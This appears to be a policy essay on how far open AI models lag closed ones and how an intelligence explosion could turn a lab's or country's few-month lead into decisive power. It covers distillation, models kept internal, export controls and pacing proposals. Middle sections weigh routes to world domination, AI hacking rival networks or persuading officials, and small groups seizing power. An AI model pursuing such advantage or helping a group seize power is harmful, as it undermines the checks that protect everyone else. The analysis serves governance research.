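The gap between open and closed models was once much wider than a few months. SemiAnalysis compared models on four tests, scaled so that the best result of each period counted as 100. Meta's Llama 2 averaged about 40, against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 was within two points of GPT-4o. Smaller open models lag further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

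A developer can also learn from a stronger rival's model by sending it many requests and training on the answers, a method called distillation. At Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, a billion tokens of answers would cost about $20,000, a tiny fraction of Anthropic's computing bill. The developer avoids much of the trial and error that went into producing those answers, but it can distil only models it can use, so the abilities of a rival's internal models don't spread this way.

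Epoch AI's estimates of training compute suggest how much compute a developer can save by following the leader. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations. The model scored within two points of GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is more than 11 times as high. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, ordinary progress over that period would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.5. Published research and distillation may explain much of the remaining difference, but so could an error in the GPT-5 estimate.

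### Models that developers hold back

Laboratories may keep stronger models in-house for longer. According to Mills, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Customers might then get business, science or mathematics products built with a model, but no access to the model itself. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

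None of the lag estimates would measure this change properly, because they all start from the best model on public sale. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. No developer publishes the lag between its internal and public models, but dates give a rough idea. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Fable 5 became available to the public in June.

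The published lag could shrink while the real one grows. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in July. The open model is six months behind the laboratory but only three months behind the public frontier. If the laboratory instead waits until October to release its model, open developers can't learn from the model's answers until then, and they match it only in November. They are now ten months behind the laboratory, but by Raschka's method the lag has fallen to one month.

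### Limits set by governments

The US government began to influence releases in June 2026, when an executive order set up a voluntary framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release (*Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). By October, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

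A month of examination is a quarter to a third of the three- or four-month lag between closed and open models. It gives officials an early look at new models, which may help them protect government systems, and it keeps paying customers further behind the laboratory.

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around the models' guardrails against hacking. Anthropic could not tell quickly enough which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount in Lawfare. Fable 5 had been publicly available for about three days, according to Raschka's dates. The models returned on July 1.

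This was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions the legal basis, because the Commerce Department itself had said that the mere possibility of access to controlled technology does not count as releasing it. Whatever the courts decide, the episode showed that customers could lose access to a model overnight, and that foreign customers were the most likely to lose it.

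Governments have much less control over models that people have already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right points in the supply chain, because developers lose control once they publish the weights. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. If officials delay paid models but cannot delay open ones, the two will be closer in capability, and both will be further behind the models inside the laboratories.

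The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, so access to models at that level also depends on what the Chinese government allows. People who have already downloaded the model could presumably keep it even if the government stopped Moonshot from publishing its next one.

### Whether a developer can keep its lead

Access would matter less if no developer could stay ahead for long. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj examine whether a developer could do so, using a framework that the economist David Teece published in 1986. Teece argued that an innovator keeps the profits from an invention if it controls either the knowledge behind it or the complementary assets that customers and competitors need to use it.

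Patents protect little of the knowledge behind AI models. Google described the Transformer in a paper anyone could read. Secrecy protects more, as does the need for craft knowledge, such as knowing which design to choose or how to handle flawed data. Azoulay and colleagues compare this to the early years of genetic engineering, when the science was public but newcomers still had to learn the work alongside its pioneers. They still expect the knowledge to spread as engineers change jobs, and doubt that secrecy will keep innovative competitors out for long.

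Azoulay and colleagues think complementary assets will protect the leaders better. These include chips and data centres, private training data, expertise in safety, and a large number of users whose behaviour helps improve the model. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market for synthetic insulin more than two decades after key patents expired, thanks to assets such as their brands and distribution. Azoulay and colleagues expect a few large firms to control the main AI models in a similar way, while newcomers build applications on top of them, as developers do for smartphones.

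They saw the best hope for open AI in a "rogue" technology giant that would give models away to weaken its competitors, and in 2024 Meta looked like that company. Meta now keeps its strongest models closed, although it still releases others. Moonshot and Amazon have partly taken over the role, so open access now depends on more than one company, though any of them could change its mind.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks that only money protects the leaders, because AI models have become commodities that any company with enough capital can produce (Nolan 2025, *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital*). His example was DeepSeek, which had rivalled the leading models with around $1.6 billion. Capital has since become a very large barrier. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year, 25 times as much.

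Money has not been enough to build the strongest model, either. On Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 4 with more than seven times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Yet GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index and Grok 4 scored 147. If the estimates are even roughly right, OpenAI knew something about training models that xAI could not make up for with more chips.

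Between November 2025 and March 2026, the top score on Epoch's index switched between OpenAI and Google four times, mostly by margins of about one point, which is well within the uncertainty. More recent leads may be larger. According to the forum post on export controls, Anthropic has pulled clearly ahead with Mythos and Fable 5, and a Claude model was still first on Raschka's list in December. But the small group of leading companies has hardly changed, and no open developer has overtaken it.

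Closed models have earned most of the revenue with a lead of only a few months. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research finding that they account for about 80 percent of use and 96 percent of revenue, which means they earn about six times as much per unit of use as open models. Brookings attributes their dominance to the difficulty of switching. For example, when OpenAI changed how other programs connect to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications had to adapt. Customers may also be willing to pay for the best model. In that case, each lead loses its value within months, but a company that keeps releasing better models can keep charging for the newest one.

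Paying customers can also help the leading laboratories stay ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories will gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. Developers of downloadable models may never see such feedback. The article predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive work such as business automation, where a low-priced model is good enough.

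Nearly everyone can use models that match the frontier of three to ten months ago. People who can pay can also use the best public model, within its guardrails and for as long as governments allow it. Only the laboratories can use the strongest models, which they keep internal. This doesn't affect competition between two accountants, because neither has the internal models, but it puts a company that competes with Anthropic or OpenAI at a disadvantage. The faster the internal models improve, the greater the disadvantage from the same lag in months.

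## What an intelligence explosion does to the gap between leader and followers

When a follower trails the leader by a fixed amount of time, the gap in capability between them depends on how fast the leader is improving. In the simplest case, the follower repeats the leader's progress exactly, three months late, which is roughly how far the best open models now lag.

If capability doubles every six months, a leader with a three-month lead is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. A firm that can tolerate this disadvantage today can tolerate it in ten years, when both systems will be about a million times as capable as they are now. Steady exponential growth is therefore a favorable case for the argument from shared access.

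In an intelligence explosion, a three-month lead becomes a larger gap in capability because capability doubles more often. The leader is 8 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every month, and about 90 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks.

With hyperbolic growth, which heads towards a vertical asymptote, the ratio keeps rising. Suppose the leader has m months left before the asymptote. The follower then has m + 3, and the equation dA/dt = k·A^p gives

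leader's capability / follower's capability = ((m + 3)/m)^(1/(p − 1))

When p is 2, this is (m + 3)/m. The central estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) make p about 1.39.

| Months left for the leader | Ratio if p = 2 | Ratio if p = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 35 |

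With p = 2, the follower is closer to the leader a year before the asymptote than it would be under exponential growth with a doubling time of six months. The ratio passes 1.4 only when the leader is about seven months from the asymptote, so someone who measured the gap early would see little cause for alarm. With p = 1.39, the ratios are higher because growth is faster at each of these points. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the same argument about whole economies. If growth is faster than exponential, a country with a small early lead pulls proportionally further ahead, even if every country follows the same path.

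The ratio would stay finite, because the time between generations can shrink only so far. Progress will also level off eventually, and a follower on the same path will reach the same level three months after the leader. The gap would therefore widen and then close, unless the leader used its lead to gain a lasting advantage.

Real followers will not repeat the leader's progress exactly. A follower with fewer chips would probably fall further behind in both time and capability, while one that could copy the leader's discoveries would catch up.

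### How much power a ratio represents

A leader with four times the capability may have less than four times the power. If capability means efficiency, the leader gets four times as much AI work out of each chip, and a follower with four times as many chips can match that output. With λ = 0.6, as in the earlier examples, four times as much research labour makes progress about 2.3 times as fast. That is a useful lead, but many companies have survived larger disadvantages.

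A fourfold lead could matter much more if it took the leader past a threshold. Suppose that breaking into a rival's military network requires finding a flaw that only the leader's model can find. Running more copies of the follower's model wouldn't help, because none of them could find the flaw. But if both models can find it, the leader's higher score gives it no advantage in this task.

The ratio also depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings and odds, so a leader that scores four times as high as its rivals on one index could score only twice as high on another. To predict what a leader could do to its rivals, we would need to know which tasks its AI can do that theirs cannot, and what else each side has, such as factories, allies and weapons.

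### From a lead to world domination

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. To gain such an advantage from a lead in AI, a company or country would have to improve its AI far beyond its rivals', keep the improvements to itself, turn them into some form of power, and do all this before anyone stopped it.

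Physical limits might prevent an AI from becoming capable enough to defeat rivals' defences. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts. It could lose a game it started at a large disadvantage, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the choices of other agents. An explosion could also stall much earlier, at the limits of silicon chips or of the available training data, and followers would then catch up. But a leader would not need a near-perfect AI, only one good enough to defeat the defences its rivals had at the time.

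Leaks could spread the leader's improvements before it had time to use them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) lists several ways advances pass between laboratories, which watch their competitors, exchange scientific information, reuse software, hire from the same pool of people and sometimes use the same models. A rival that stole the leader's newest model would catch up that day, but it would fall behind again without enough chips to continue the research. If capability doubled every month, the leader's model would be 8 times as capable as the stolen one after three months. But an explosion might make secrets easier to keep. If AI did the research, fewer people would know how the improvements worked, and if the laboratory kept its models internal, rivals could not train on their answers.

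A design for a better drone or missile is useless until somebody has found the materials and built a factory, which takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI and robots to shorten this work greatly in what they call an industrial explosion, in which robots build the factories that make more robots. They expect it to begin fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. Later, industrial output might double every few years or even every few months, and they take the growth of living organisms as evidence that doubling times of days or weeks may be possible.

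Suppose two countries have equal industries, and one starts this process three months before the other. If output doubles every year, the leader has only 19 percent more when the follower starts. If output doubles every two weeks, the leader has about 90 times as much. A lead of a few months in AI could therefore close before the leader had used it to build many factories, or it could become overwhelming if robots multiplied as fast as some organisms do.

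Some forms of power need little new hardware, since an AI can attack computer networks or persuade officials with the chips it already runs on. A leader could also use a brief advantage to take things that outlast it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, which increased its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology, and is still powerful largely because of that land. A future leader might take rare minerals, sites for power stations, or resources in space. A country that claimed most of the solar system's resources could dominate the others without fighting them or making them poorer.

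Rivals would probably react before the leader had finished, and they would not need equally good AI to do it. A country with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, and one without might sabotage a data centre. If a rival had 1,000 warheads and the leader could destroy or intercept 99 percent of them, ten would still get through. This is a strong objection to the idea that a few months' lead would be enough for world domination, but it is not very reassuring. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if a country expected its rival to develop a nearly perfect missile defence, it might feel pressure to attack while its own weapons still worked.

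World domination would require all four steps, and a lead of a few months would probably not be enough unless industry also grew extremely fast. A narrower advantage would require much less. A country might gain control of another's computer networks, for instance, or a small group inside a government might seize power at home.

### The September 2026 warning

Chan and colleagues describe these narrower advantages. Their paper appeared on September 28, 2026, with 22 authors, including neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write that existing checks on power depend on nobody being able to "vastly out-think and out-execute the others." An explosion might help a country turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. The summary in GovAI's *What If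 Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* extends this to modest leads in AI capability of any kind.

The paper also considers power within countries. People with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade important decision-makers. If AI took over the work of officials and soldiers, anyone who wanted to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate.

The warning rests mainly on estimates of how fast AI could improve once it does all the research. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that could take up to eight hours. If an expert-level AI used the same number for a day's research, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas leading laboratories now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for a range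 of 2 million to 200 million, and assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than present models.

In their estimate, efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

That estimate depends on a surprisingly high value of λ. The paper averages estimates from three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. Jones assumed that λ is at most 1. With λ = 0.6 and the same ratio of λ to β, the tenfold speedup would take about 37 months instead of 17. The ranges for r in two of the three areas also extend below 1. The paper acknowledges this uncertainty, and its calculation doesn't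 account for any shortage of compute or data.

The paper's figures can be used to estimate how far behind a follower would be, though the paper does not do this itself. At the start, a leader would have software about 1.5 times as good as that of a follower three months behind. When the leader's progress was ten times as fast, its software would be about 11 times as good as the follower's. If the figures are right, a modest lead could become a large one within a year and a half. Whether it would be decisive depends on the later steps, for which the paper offers arguments and examples but no estimates.

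Chan and colleagues themselves give several reasons why it might not be. AI could surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before it surpassed them in everything else, which would give society more time to respond. Experiments, supply chains and regulators would still delay new technology. Capabilities might spread to other countries and companies, and some capabilities might help defenders more than attackers.

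The authors have three groups of proposals:

- **Finding out what is happening.** Governments would require AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, and how they divide spending between people and compute. Independent auditors might also work inside the companies.
- **Controlling the pace.** Governments might set safety conditions for continued development or limit how much capabilities can rise in a given period. They would also prepare ways to pause particular research projects and to check whether other countries were keeping to an agreement.
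- **Preparing for the effects.** Governments would write emergency plans, fund defences against biological attacks, and make sure that their own AI follows the law. Citizens would get access to AI that could help them detect and challenge its unlawful use.

To reduce the risk of war, the authors also suggest that countries share information about incidents and say in advance how they would try to deter one another. They want this work to start now, because an explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking. But they warn that powers to slow AI research could widen the gap between companies if a government used them against every developer except one it favoured.

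### When sharing speeds everyone up

Spreading the leader's discoveries looks like an obvious way to keep it from getting too far ahead. Burtsev's model suggests that this could also make an explosion more likely. He measures the feedback in an AI laboratory with a reproduction number, much as epidemiologists do for a disease:

R = χ·a / σ

Here a is how much research could speed up when AI improves, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing and development to reach the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. This σ is not the elasticity of substitution, which has the same symbol. With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, R is 0.75, so each small improvement leads to another only three quarters as large, and the effect dies away. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one.

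When laboratories learn from each other, an improvement in one also leads to improvements in the others. Suppose there are three laboratories, each with an R of 0.7, and each improvement also has an effect of 0.2 in each of the other two. The total effect of an improvement is then 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. After ten rounds, the combined effect is 2.6 times as large as the original improvement. In an isolated laboratory, it would have shrunk to less than 3 percent of its original size. The field can therefore be self-amplifying even if no laboratory would be on its own.

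Burtsev simulates three ways of organising AI research. In the closed scenario, laboratories share little, and the leader gradually pulls away from the others. In the open scenario, they share a great deal. In the global scenario, competing blocs spend more on research but learn from each other slowly. He uses AGI to mean broadly competent AI, and places it halfway to the highest level that present methods can reach. Superintelligence is 80 percent of the way there.

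| Scenario | Research effort | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

Open exchange leads to superintelligence about four years sooner than closed laboratories do, despite 20 percent less research effort. It also shortens the time between AGI and superintelligence, when society would most need to adapt, by more than half.

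These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev set the model's timescale so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback from AI, and he chose the amount of sharing in each scenario to illustrate the mechanism. The scenarios also differ in how long an improvement takes to speed up research, so sharing does not explain all of the difference between them. The underlying arithmetic does not depend on these choices, but nobody has measured how much one laboratory's progress helps another. If the effect is 0.1 instead of 0.2 in the example with three laboratories, the total is 0.9 and improvements die away.

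If a laboratory sells access to a model that is good at AI research, its rivals can use the model in their own research, even if the laboratory publishes nothing. Shared access to models could therefore narrow the gap between laboratories and also bring an intelligence explosion closer.

### Spreading access or slowing down

If the leader keeps its discoveries secret, progress may be slower overall, but whoever controls the leading AI could end up far more powerful than everyone else. If the leader shares them, the gap will probably be smaller, but progress may be faster and more people will have dangerous capabilities. A government could also slow the whole field, so that being the same number of months behind matters less.

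MacAskill and Moorhouse favour wide access within and between countries. They argue that if only a small group had the advice of a superintelligent AI, the rest of society might be unable to hold that group to account, because courts, parliaments and journalists would have far worse advisers. Governments may already be at a disadvantage, since American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best public models in 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want democratic countries to divide data centres and chip production among themselves, so that none of them controls everything. They would still restrict dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a biological weapon.

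Wide access would protect these institutions only if it came quickly. If capability doubled every month, a parliament that got each model three months late would be using AI an eighth as capable as the developer's. A policy that covers only models on public sale would not shorten that delay.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also see a use for a strong lead, which is hard to combine with wide access. A country far ahead of its rivals could slow down at the most dangerous stage without being overtaken. To make its lead acceptable to the others, it could promise to share power and wealth afterwards. They think countries should make such agreements before anyone knows who will win, because most would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the benefits to a 20 percent chance of getting everything. A country that had already won would have no reason to agree. They acknowledge that it would be difficult to make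 the promise believable.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development but opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian countries to build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed speed limits as part of a law for frontier AI. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait.

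A wait that applied to everyone would narrow the gap in capability even if nobody shared anything. If it increased the doubling time from one month to two, a leader three months ahead would be 2.8 times as capable as the follower instead of 8 times. But if the wait applied only to the leader, a single 90-day wait could erase its three-month lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the proposed wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an international agreement necessary.

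Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses this as hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from AI at a critical level, so the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland estimates that the promise would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

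Amodei's wait could allow wide access, because it restricts only the use of a new model for AI research. A developer could still let hospitals use the model to study diseases and governments use it to repair their software. But the developer would have to stop customers from secretly using the model to build better AI, which might be hard to distinguish from ordinary programming. It could not stop them at all if the model's weights were public, so it would have to keep the weights private until the wait was over.
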